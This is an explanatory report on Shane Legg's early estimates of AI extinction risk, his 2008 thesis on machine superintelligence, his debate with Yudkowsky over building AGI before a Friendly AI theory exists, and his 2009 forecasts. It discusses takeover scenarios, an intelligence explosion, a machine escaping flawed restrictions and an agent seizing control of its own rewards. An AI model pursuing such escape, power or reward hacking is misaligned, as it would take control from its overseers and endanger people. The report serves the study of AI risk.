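# Shane Legg's early estimates of extinction risk from AI, and his later work at Google DeepMind

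## Shane Legg and the discussion of AI risk in the 2000s

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014. As of September 2026, his title is co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

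Legg has spent much of his working life trying to build AGI, but he also warned that it might end badly, at a time when few of his colleagues would discuss the matter. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. In a June 2011 interview, he put the chance of human extinction soon after the arrival of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". This estimate is easy to misread because the question included conditions and Legg gave his answer with several reservations.

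### From New Zealand to DeepMind

Legg finished his first degree at the University of Waikato in 1996 and went on to a master's at the University of Auckland. Biographies usually date the master's to 1996 as well, though the published thesis is dated March 1997. The thesis was about Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction in which every computable explanation of the data receives some weight and shorter explanations receive more. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, and returned to academia in 2003, according to his biography in a talk notice on the events site Upcoming (2009). One of his employers was Webmind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In the early 2000s Legg and Goertzel helped bring the term "artificial general intelligence" into use.

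Legg wrote his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimal general agent, which needs unlimited computation and so cannot be built. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter complained that nobody really knows what intelligence is, especially in machines very different from people, and proposed a formal definition. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), grew out of that work. He defended it on 17 June 2008 (USI, 2008), and it was accepted the same day (Legg, 2008).

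Most of the thesis is mathematics. Legg collected definitions of intelligence, used AIXI to construct a general measure of it, and proved discouraging results about what real programs can do. Any algorithm that predicts very well across a broad enough class of sequences must be complicated, and past a certain level of power, nobody can prove that a given algorithm has that power. Legg discussed whether anyone should build intelligent machines only in the final section, which is between two and three pages long. He noted in the preface that this concluding discussion was his own and previously unpublished.

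The thesis won Legg a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the Swiss National Science Foundation gave him a postdoctoral grant. He worked for a time as a postdoctoral researcher in finance at Lugano. By October 2009 he was a research associate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London, and he met Hassabis at the university that year. In the undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked what he was working on. Legg listed cognitive bias in financial markets, learning algorithms and neural networks, and then the safety of advanced AI. The mention of financial markets suggests that the interview took place around the time of his finance post. If so, safety was by then one of his several stated research interests.

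DeepMind was founded in November 2010. Alongside his scientific work, Legg is now a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. The institute lists him as first author of its opening essay.

### A subject "almost taboo"

Very little of this would have looked like a sensible career in 2008. In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg conceded that he had chosen its title to provoke. He wrote that the idea of superintelligent machines was "almost taboo" among researchers, who saw it as science fiction. They preferred to assure the public that the world's smartest computer was perhaps as smart as an ant.

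He traced this attitude to the field's history. After some early successes in the 1960s, AI researchers promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, one of the pioneers, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A decade of conspicuous failures followed, and the funding agencies, which had expected intelligent machines, cut their support in what the field came to call the "AI winter". Expert systems, programs that encode the rules a human specialist applies, brought a short revival in the early 1980s but also disappointed. Some researchers stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence", and those who still spoke of human-level machines met with disapproval.

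By the time Legg was writing, optimism about AI had begun to recover. Algorithms and hardware had improved steadily since the early 1990s, funding was returning, and a few people spoke of an "AI spring". Major conferences had held workshops on human-level AI, and there were small meetings on AGI and on the safety of powerful machine intelligence. Legg still considered these ideas fringe. He wrote that most researchers remained very sceptical that truly intelligent machines would appear within their lifetimes. That scepticism largely explains why they said so little about risk, since people see no reason to work now on a danger they think is centuries away.

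The general public had other reasons for doubt. Many people believed that a machine could only do what its programmers had told it to do, or that human minds contained some ingredient no machine could have. Legg dismissed the first belief as a myth and compared the second to vitalism, the old doctrine that living things run on a special force. He thought such views survived because few people knew that AI was already in use, reading handwritten addresses in postal sorting offices and checking credit card payments for fraud.

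This account comes from one participant, who wanted the subject to receive more attention. Some facts in the thesis suggest that the subject was not entirely taboo. A national science foundation paid for the research, the magazine *New Scientist* reported on it, and a committee of professors from four countries passed it. "Almost taboo" seems about right, since a doctoral student could write about superintelligence if he accompanied it with theorems. The summary in the university's notice, whose use of "we" suggests that Legg drafted it himself, describes the ending of the thesis as "a more speculative note" on whether highly intelligent machines might exist in the foreseeable future and what their significance might be, but does not mention danger.

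Reluctance to name the goal was still visible two years later. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis stalling mid-sentence before saying "AGI" at a conference in San Francisco in August 2010. The pause is weak evidence of reluctance, and he was nervous anyway, but he was about three months from founding a company to build AGI.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

The people who did discuss the danger mostly worked outside AI research. Legg named Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Martin Rees, the astronomer who was then president of the Royal Society. He called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American body now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, perhaps the premier organisation devoted to the safe and beneficial development of powerful AI.

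SIAI's main idea was Friendly AI, a 2000s term for AI designed to stay safe for humanity however capable it becomes. Its designers would have to settle beforehand what its goals would lead it to do once it was too powerful for people to correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's principal research fellow, was the main writer on the subject. Legg mentioned his work with interest and added that none of it had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. A researcher looking into AI risk in 2008 would therefore have found much of the material on SIAI's website and little in a university library.

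SIAI was trying to widen its audience. Speakers at a conference it organised in 2007 included Rodney Brooks, who directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; the investor Peter Thiel; and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Legg took the calibre of the speakers as a sign that people were starting to take the issues seriously. He may have read a little too much into it, since the speakers could be willing to discuss advanced AI without believing it was dangerous.

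Evidence from 2011 suggests that the message had not spread far. On 10 May, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to ask whether SIAI had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. According to a paraphrased transcript that both men edited, Tallinn replied that he knew little of SIAI's research output (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He thought that its most important contribution, by far, was to have pointed out the problem, and he had learned from conversations with AI developers that they "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". This was an impression from private conversations rather than a survey, but it dates from a month before Legg's own interview and agrees with what Legg had written three years earlier.

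Legg was close to this circle but not on SIAI's staff. The institute included Hutter's work in its core readings because AIXI was the only comprehensive mathematical theory of superintelligence available. A doctoral student with ties to SIAI was examining whether the theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines, and Legg hoped his own introduction to AIXI would draw more people into such work. His praise of SIAI therefore came from a sympathiser, but he did not adopt all of its views and came to disagree with it about what to work on first.

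### Terms

This report uses AGI in the sense given above, but definitions vary. Constantin reports that the DeepMind Institute's launch essay defines it more strictly, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, so a machine could meet the definition above without meeting this one.

The 2011 interview used the phrase "human-level AI", then the usual term for a machine with roughly human abilities. Legg found it vague, since any real machine will be better than people at some things and worse at others.

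A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human across a wide range of tasks. The difference between superintelligence and human-level AI matters for any estimate of risk. Building a machine that only equals a competent person would, at least at first, be like adding one more competent person. Most arguments about extinction concern what happens if the machine or its builders then make it more capable.

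An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The interviewer in 2011 used the phrase more narrowly, to mean events that cause extinction.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The notation is P(A | B), which one reads as "the probability of A given B". Suppose that the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain on Saturday, and that the organisers of an open-air concert will cancel half the time if it rains. Then P(cancelled | rain) is 50%. The chance that rain stops the concert is much lower, because it has to rain first:

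P(rain and cancelled) = P(rain) × P(cancelled | rain) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%.

In 2011, Legg answered a question about the probability of extinction given "badly done AI". Quoting his figure without that condition could overstate his estimate of the overall risk.

### Legg's early statements

Legg's recorded views on AI risk from before the sale to Google are few and mostly short. His only known estimate of the probability of extinction from before 2014 is in the June 2011 interview, though he may have given others at talks or on forums, where records are incomplete. The other probabilities in his early material concern the arrival of AI. In his thesis, "at least a small probability" refers to the chance that intelligent machines would arrive in the foreseeable future. His December 2011 forecast gives probabilities for when human-level AGI might appear and does not address what would follow.

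- **June 2008:** the doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, whose last section asks whether building intelligent machines is a good idea.
- **2008–2009:** comments on internet forums and a post on his own blog, together with a public talk. Upcoming's notice of the talk, added in October 2009, has as the last item on its programme "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?"
- **17 June 2011:** the interview with Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote under the name XiXiDu and who had begun that year to put a standard set of questions about AI risk to various people. One version of the wiki entry for the series, XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, calls it "unreflective, poorly thought-out".
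- **31 December 2011:** a forecast of when human-level AGI would arrive, which Legg left unchanged from earlier years.

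## The 2008 thesis: why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous

The earliest of these statements rests on an argument that runs through the thesis's thirteen-page last chapter. Legg thought the consequences of a superintelligent machine would be so large that even a small chance of one deserved serious thought, so he tried to show only that nobody could rule it out. He did not try to prove that anyone would build one, or to say when.

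### Brains are not the limit

Legg first had to show that a machine could be more intelligent than a person. He took the brain to be a physical machine and asked whether it was likely to be the best one possible. According to Legg, an adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, which suits an animal that has to carry it around. Computers could be built on a scale that was not possible for evolution. A large supercomputer of the time could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and draw 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much power as a brain, and a few billion dollars would have paid for much larger machines.

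The brain's parts are also slow. Legg compared the axon, the fibre that carries signals away from a nerve cell, with a wire on a microchip:

| | Axon | Microchip wire | Legg's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Frequency | a few hundred hertz at most | 4 billion hertz | 20 million times higher |

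That ratio is too generous because it uses the speed of light in a vacuum as the wire speed, which signals on a real chip do not reach. The error matters little, since Legg concluded only that engineers could probably improve on axons by at least a few orders of magnitude. He conceded that some people would object to comparing a nerve spike with an electrical pulse.

Legg also thought a machine could use better methods than the brain does. The brain's methods may be close to ideal for some tasks, but a basic calculator beats the fastest human savant at arithmetic. A machine could use a different specialised method for each kind of problem, and it could copy knowledge from another machine instead of spending years at school. Machines already flew higher and moved faster than any animal, and Legg saw no reason why they could not also surpass humans in intelligence.

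This is the best-supported step in the chapter, but it concerns only what is possible. A sceptic in 2008 could have accepted every figure and replied that computers had been faster than neurons for decades without becoming intelligent, so they evidently lacked something other than speed. Legg partly agreed, writing that designing such a machine might be beyond human abilities.

### Several routes, none obviously closed

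One approach was to start from theory and scale AIXI down to something a real computer could run. Researchers had tried this, but none of the results came close to AIXI's power, and Legg's own theorems on prediction ruled out some of the more ambitious versions. He thought a theoretical breakthrough was possible but could not say how likely it was.

Another approach was to copy the brain. Legg pointed out that a simulation can work without anyone understanding the whole system, as long as its basic units behave correctly and are connected correctly. Much of the brain also seemed irrelevant to the project because it regulates breathing, hunger, sleep and similar functions. The important part was the neocortex, which handles vision, language, planning and logical thought and has much the same layered structure throughout. Legg cited an experiment in which researchers altered a ferret's brain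 at birth so that the visual region received sound and the auditory region received sight. Each region learned to process its new input, which suggested that a single learning mechanism might account for much of what the neocortex does.

A group at IBM had already reported a simulation on the scale of a mouse's neocortex, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, running at a seventh of real speed. For the human cortex, Legg used a rough estimate of 10^16 operations a second, based on 10^14 synapses and about 100 signals a second at each. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 could perform 10^15. He thought a powerful enough computer was ten years away if the estimate was a hundred times too low.

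The remaining route was artificial evolution, in which a program generates many candidate designs, keeps the best and varies them. Natural evolution took about 4 billion years, but some 3 billion of those passed before multicellular life appeared, and it never selected for intelligence itself. Researchers could skip the early stages and select for intelligence directly, but Legg thought they might still not have enough computing power to succeed.

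Legg did not estimate how likely any of the three routes was to work, and concluded only that it is "not obvious that they will all fail". As an illustration, if each route had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But the chances are not independent. Too little computing power would hurt both brain simulation and evolution, and all three routes could fail if intelligence is much harder to produce than anyone expects. Legg's conclusion is also a weak claim, and a sceptic could say that it would have been true of many technologies that never arrived.

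### The intelligence explosion, and a missing proviso

Legg wrote that after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful machine would "for sure" follow shortly. He then quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting process an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

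Legg's quotation ends with Good's remark that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good's original sentence continues with the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (Good 1966, which Legg and others date to 1965). Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the sentence with this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

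The shortened version was widely used. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation at the same word as Legg, and a book extract on Gizmodo criticizes people who quote the passage for almost always leaving out the condition. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it. Nothing in the thesis indicates why Legg ended the quotation where he did. The cut changes what Good appears to be saying, since "the last invention that man need ever make" sounds like a promise on its own. With the condition included, the benefit depends on keeping the machine under control, and Good was counting on the machine itself to explain how.

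Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the general worry further back, to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that an explosion of this kind might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, in case several came into conflict. Even so, his later paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

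Legg's step from a first success to an intelligence explosion is the least defended part of the chapter. Building a larger machine takes money and a willing sponsor, and both could plausibly be found. But an explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next one too much harder to find, which Legg did not discuss. If every gain in intelligence took ten times as much effort as the one before, progress could slow down even with machines doing the work.

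How easily the first machine could be scaled up also depends on how it was built. A brain simulation might need the most powerful computer in the world, in which case nobody could run a much bigger simulation until somebody had built a better computer. A clever algorithm that worked on an ordinary computer would be far easier to scale up. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, partly because an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. That reason is much weaker if hardware is scarce.

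### Measuring intelligence

Legg argued that humans dominate life on Earth through intelligence, not size, strength or speed, so a machine significantly more intelligent than humans would be a source of enormous power. Whether this follows depends on what intelligence is, which the thesis defines with unusual precision.

In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter had turned this into a formula, the universal intelligence measure:

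Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it. How it works inside does not matter.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a whole world. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and with rewards, which are numbers that tell the agent how well it is doing.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
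- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is essentially the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment carries in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's overall score.

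The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It gives higher scores to agents that, on average, use this principle well. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a practical test of it.

Here is a toy version with three environments and two agents. Real programs would be much longer than these.

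| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | V for a chess program | V for a generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.2 |

Chess program: (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0) + (1/32 × 1) ≈ 0.03

Generalist: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.2) ≈ 0.33

The generalist scores more than ten times as much despite playing poor chess. Legg made the same point about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which by this measure is less intelligent than an agent that can only learn to predict endless strings of zeros or ones. He admitted this was counter-intuitive.

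At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. With a small change to how it counts rewards, it gets the highest possible score on the scale, so Legg treated it as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent.

### Does the definition make the machine powerful?

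Near the end of the thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would "by definition" be capable of achieving "a vast range of goals". This follows from his definition of intelligence as that ability, but the definition doesn't establish whether a machine that people might actually build would have it.

A high score also does not guarantee competence where it would matter most. In the toy example, an agent that was perfect at both button games and hopeless at chess would score 0.375 out of a possible 0.406, or 92% of the maximum. Human politics and industry are far more complicated than chess, so their weight in the full sum would be tiny. Legg's claim that an agent with a high score must also do reasonably well in many complex environments holds only if "high" means very close to the maximum. He did not know how well a human would score, and suggested that some machine learning algorithms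 might not score much lower.

The score also depends on which universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, is used to measure complexity. A different choice changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg acknowledged the problem and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of Turing machine is restricted. He also proved, for a simplified finite version, a "No Free Lunch" result, a type of theorem showing that all agents perform equally well when averaged over all problems with equal weight. Legg had already answered an objection of this type by pointing out that his measure does not weight all environments equally. These objections concern how to measure intelligence, and a machine could be dangerous even if no one agreed on its score.

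A more serious difficulty is that power depends on more than ability. Even a perfect player cannot force a win at noughts and crosses, and an agent with no useful actions available cannot achieve its goals, however clever it is. A sceptic might add that the cleverest people do not run the world, and that humanity's dominance owes a good deal to hands, language and large-scale cooperation. To answer this, Legg would have needed to explain how a machine gets from solving problems to controlling resources, and the chapter does not do so.

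Legg was better prepared for the philosopher John Searle's objection that a system might give all the right answers without understanding them. He replied that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it does not matter in practice, and if it does, the measure already captures the difference. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cited the thesis to support a similar point, that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

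### Which goals?

In Legg's framework, the environment sets the agent's goal through rewards. Suppose the toy example had a fourth environment, identical to the chess game except that it rewarded losing. An agent with a very high score would have to be good at losing too. The measure records how well an agent pursues whatever goal it has, so an agent with a high score could have goals that people would welcome or goals that would be disastrous for them.

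Some critics had complained that an agent which cannot choose its own goals is not intelligent. Legg answered that denying machines this choice was "probably a good idea", since people would want to set the main objective themselves. He also noticed a related problem: an agent with complete control over its own rewards could constantly give itself the maximum, much as a person might take a perfect drug. He treated this as a flaw in the formal set-up that a separate reward system would fix, and did not mention it again when he discussed the dangers.

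### "Power amplifies intention"

The thesis ends with Lord Acton's 1887 remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this perhaps too pessimistic about human nature. He wrote that "power amplifies intention" and is neither good nor evil in itself. If anything were ever to approach absolute power, he wrote, a superintelligent machine "would come close". He added that with careful preparation, people might avert disaster and even bring about an age of unprecedented prosperity.

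Legg did not say whose intention he meant. If he meant the builders' intention, the danger comes from bad people with a powerful tool, or from good people who give it the wrong objective. If he meant the machine's own, the argument needs a reason to think that its goals would differ from what people intended and that the difference would do harm, and Legg gave none in the chapter. A sceptic could therefore accept his claims about near-absolute power and still say that a machine that does what its owners want is a political problem, to be handled like other dangerous technologies. This seems the biggest gap in the argument, although Legg was claiming only that the outcome could be very good or very bad.

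He also gave no probability of catastrophe. He wrote of a "nightmare scenario" and of disaster, but not of extinction, so he was less explicit than Good had been half a century earlier.

Legg used history to argue for acting early. Technology has tended to advance in leaps while ethics has followed slowly, often only after the damage was visible. People argued for centuries over principles that now seem obvious, such as racial equality and equality between the sexes, and many still reject them. Legg wrote that if everyone waited until intelligent machines were clearly on the way, it would be too late to think the issues through.

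The strength of this case depends on how likely intelligent machines are to arrive at all. A one-in-ten chance of an enormous change within a lifetime would justify a good deal of work, but a one-in-a-billion chance would have to compete with many other remote possibilities. It is also hard to prepare for a machine when nobody knows how it will work. But Legg asked only for more people to discuss the subject and study its theory, and he did not suggest that anyone stop trying to build intelligent machines.

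## Why Legg expected safety theory to come too late, and helped found DeepMind

In his thesis, Legg had asked people to think about the dangers of intelligent machines before anyone knew how to build one. A few months later, he was telling people studying those dangers that they would probably not finish in time. This belief helps explain why he decided to help build AGI even though he feared it.

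### The 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had given up his early plans for AGI. He published the post on 30 September on the blog Overcoming Bias, and it is now on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it. He wrote that in late 2002 he had looked back at his 1997 designs and seen that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him. His new rule was not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

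Legg used to make the usual objection himself, that a cautious team would lose to a careless one. He now thought that losing to a rival seemed far more real to AGI researchers than killing everyone by mistake.

Legg replied in the comments within days; their exact dates are lost, but the thread was active on 3 October. As he understood it, Yudkowsky planned to find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because a team without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things about safety. He also expected somebody else to build the first powerful AGI before such a team found its solution. He added later in the thread that the Singularity Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

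The standard Yudkowsky set helps explain why Legg expected the work to take so long. Yudkowsky told another commenter that he wanted a precise statement of what made the AI friendly, and a mathematical proof that the initial program had this property as long as the chips behaved as they should. He said he was not asking for complete certainty, but he also wanted a theory of what would happen when the AI modified itself. He did not claim to have any of this in 2008, and said his past failures had kept him from writing code.

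Legg summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that machine was likely to be the one that mattered. He thought a proof about a theoretical design would be of little use if it came after an AGI had killed people. He also thought it might not be hard to improve on what others would do, because most AI researchers he talked to, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, considered AGI safety a nutty idea. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety.

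The remark is a comparison between two hypothetical machines, assuming somebody will build one of them, rather than a forecast. Legg gave no number for either, and the comment doesn't indicate how likely he thought it was that people would die.

### Is half-finished safety work worth anything?

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that safety was something a team could do more or less of. He replied that Friendly AI was a kind of AGI research in which large parts of the design space were already known to be unstable, and that "do the right thing" was not a module somebody could add. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall, which would be just as hard to climb however much time anyone had.

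Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, developed the point at length, and Yudkowsky praised his reply. Nesov agreed that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of working would be worth using if doom was otherwise almost certain. But he would call such a plan a design for Friendly AI, though a poor one, and he thought people who merely did their best would not have one. He compared the problem to finding a 150-bit secret key. Someone who has found the first 100 bits gains nothing from finding another 10 unless they also find the last 40. The extra 10 bits make guessing the rest about a thousand times more likely, but the odds are still hopeless, going from about 1 in 10^15 to about 1 in 10^12.

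A commenter called Yvain asked how much safety research a team should do before going ahead at full speed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful team has a 30% chance of finishing first if it starts building now, and a 2% chance if it first completes a theory of Friendly AI. Suppose also that any rival's machine would be fatal. The chance of a good outcome is then the chance the careful team wins multiplied by the chance its machine is safe.

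| Strategy | Finishes first | Machine is safe | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, if partial safety work helps | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Build now, if partial safety work barely helps | 30% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Complete the theory first | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

Legg's strategy does about three times better than Yudkowsky's in the first case and 600 times worse in the second. The two men could therefore agree that a race was under way and still disagree about which strategy to follow.

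Nobody could settle this in 2008, when there was no AGI design to examine. Nesov's view is most convincing if the first machine becomes so powerful so quickly that one flaw in its restrictions would let it escape. If its builders have months or years to find and correct mistakes, ordinary care would help much more. The dispute therefore depended heavily on whether an intelligence explosion would happen, the step Legg had defended least in his thesis.

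Nesov had said that nature kills people whether or not they maximised their chances. Legg replied that it would also kill anyone committed to Friendly AI theory if somebody else launched the first AGI. Impatient with the metaphors, he asked for a concrete example in which maximising the safety of that AGI would be wrong. Nesov did not give one, but explained that he had treated safety as pass or fail because the target was so small. He had no objection to "working on safety" if it meant stopping the deployment of an AGI and using its design to develop a friendly one.

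That is close to agreement, with the large condition that the leading team would have to stop when it was closest to success. Legg did not explain in the thread how anyone would get it to do so.

Carl Shulman accepted that it could make sense to cut back on precautions if a more reckless competitor would otherwise win, but warned that people go wrong when self-interest biases how they apply this reasoning. Almost any competitor can look more reckless from the outside. If several teams each cut corners because of the others, all the machines become more dangerous, which the table above does not account for.

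Yudkowsky hoped there was a limit to how clever a researcher could be and still go ahead without a precise theory, so that anyone able to build AGI would see the problem and stop first. Legg was an awkward case for this hope because he had read the arguments and accepted that AGI might kill everyone, yet two years later he helped start a company to build it. Yudkowsky could reply that Legg had not yet understood how hard the problem was, but this reply makes the supposed limit difficult to test.

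### What Legg thought the machine might want

In his thesis, Legg had left it unclear whether the danger came from people's intentions or from the machine's own. He was a little clearer in other comments to Yudkowsky, which seem to date from about the same time, since he mentions being busy with models of cognitive bias in finance. He argued that a superintelligent machine would certainly understand human morality, because it could not predict human behaviour without grasping the moral views people express in soap operas, political debates and phone calls about break-ups.

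He did not find this reassuring, because the machine would benefit from understanding people whether it meant to "deliver us into paradise" or to eliminate humanity like a disease. So he took seriously the possibility that a machine would have hostile aims, though he still gave no reason to think such aims were likely.

He also defended a more limited system that would only make predictions. It would be an advanced version of an existing statistical method called context tree weighting, running on enormous amounts of data and hardware, and it might forecast financial markets or find other important patterns. Legg thought this would be much less open-ended than the systems Yudkowsky feared. But when Nesov suggested that a predictor might come to treat the world outside its box as part of its own computation, Legg conceded that the difference between the two kinds of system could be very small,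 and wrote that if so, "this would really be bad news".

### The Halloween scenario

Legg gave his argument a date in a talk at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. About 50 people came to hear it at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group. According to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, the last of Legg's 43 slides presented "A vision of the early 2020's", based on three assumptions:

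1. Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations a second, would be widely available.
2. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that could explain and replicate deep belief networks. These were neural networks with many layers, which learned one layer at a time.
3. Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, meaning learning from reward.

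Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some would get promising enough results to gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would run at an exaflop, or 10^18 calculations a second. Wood warned that an algorithm almost at human level on a desktop machine would suddenly have a thousand times as much computing power, and that the results might be completely unpredictable. Legg also concluded that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then, because the people working on it did not expect to have made significant progress.

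Legg (2009) explained more of his reasoning five weeks later, on 7 December, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He believed that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. His central guess for roughly human-level AGI was about 2025, so a safety theory still missing in the early 2020s would be very late.

Desktop computing fell somewhat short of Legg's forecast. He reported that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could manage about 10^13 calculations a second, a factor of 100 short of a petaflop. Nvidia's best consumer card of late 2022, the GeForce RTX 4090, peaked at about 8.3 × 10^13 at the same numerical precision, so two of them reached about a sixth of a petaflop. At the much lower precision that neural networks can tolerate, a single card could in theory pass a petaflop, though few people owned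 one. Supercomputers came closer to his forecast. Legg expected 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, and the American supercomputer Frontier passed that mark on the standard test in 2022.

Deep networks other than deep belief networks did become powerful. Researchers largely dropped layer-by-layer training after 2012, when networks that trained all their layers together began to win image recognition contests. In the December post, Legg made a broader prediction. He expected some mixture of deep belief networks and several other methods to produce models good enough to do the work of the brain's cortex within an AGI. By 2020 large neural networks could write fluent text and produce convincing photographs of people who did not exist, but nobody had a theory of why such networks work so well, if that is what "explain" meant.

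**Reinforcement learning in the brain** is the hardest to judge. When Legg asked leading researchers whether they would understand it within ten years, they said they already had a good idea of how it worked. The basic theory, that dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, was still the leading one in the early 2020s. But Legg also expected neuroscientists to work out within a year or so which of three known algorithms the brain was using, and they were still arguing about fundamentals a decade later. In 2022 a group led by Huijeong Jeong and Vijay Namboodiri proposed in *Science* that dopamine serves a different kind of learning.

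Legg's first conclusion was right about the number of groups but mostly wrong about their designs, which owed less to the brain than he expected. His second was essentially right, since the successful groups did get enormous computers, usually from technology companies. But the sudden jump from desktop to supercomputer did not happen, because the strongest systems needed huge machines from the start. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train, or ten years on the desktop computer Legg imagined, and no hardware a thousand times more powerful was available to move it to.

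Legg's prediction about Friendly AI was right. In the early 2020s, companies trained their models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This made the models behave much better, but it did not guarantee that a machine more capable than its raters would behave well. In 2009 this prediction was his least daring, since the specialists agreed with it.

Wood saw two ways to respond. One was to move researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, which looked very hard with so many independent groups around the world. The other was to find reasons to think AGI would take longer, but he considered it reckless to rely on that. Legg also hoped AGI would take longer. When Shulman told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, strongly disagreed with his dates, Legg answered under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, "Let's hope that he's right."

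### "Funding safe AGI"

Before the talk, Legg had described what he would do instead of waiting for a theory. In "Funding safe AGI", an August 2009 blog post, he wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail.

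He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on others with new ideas. Some people would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

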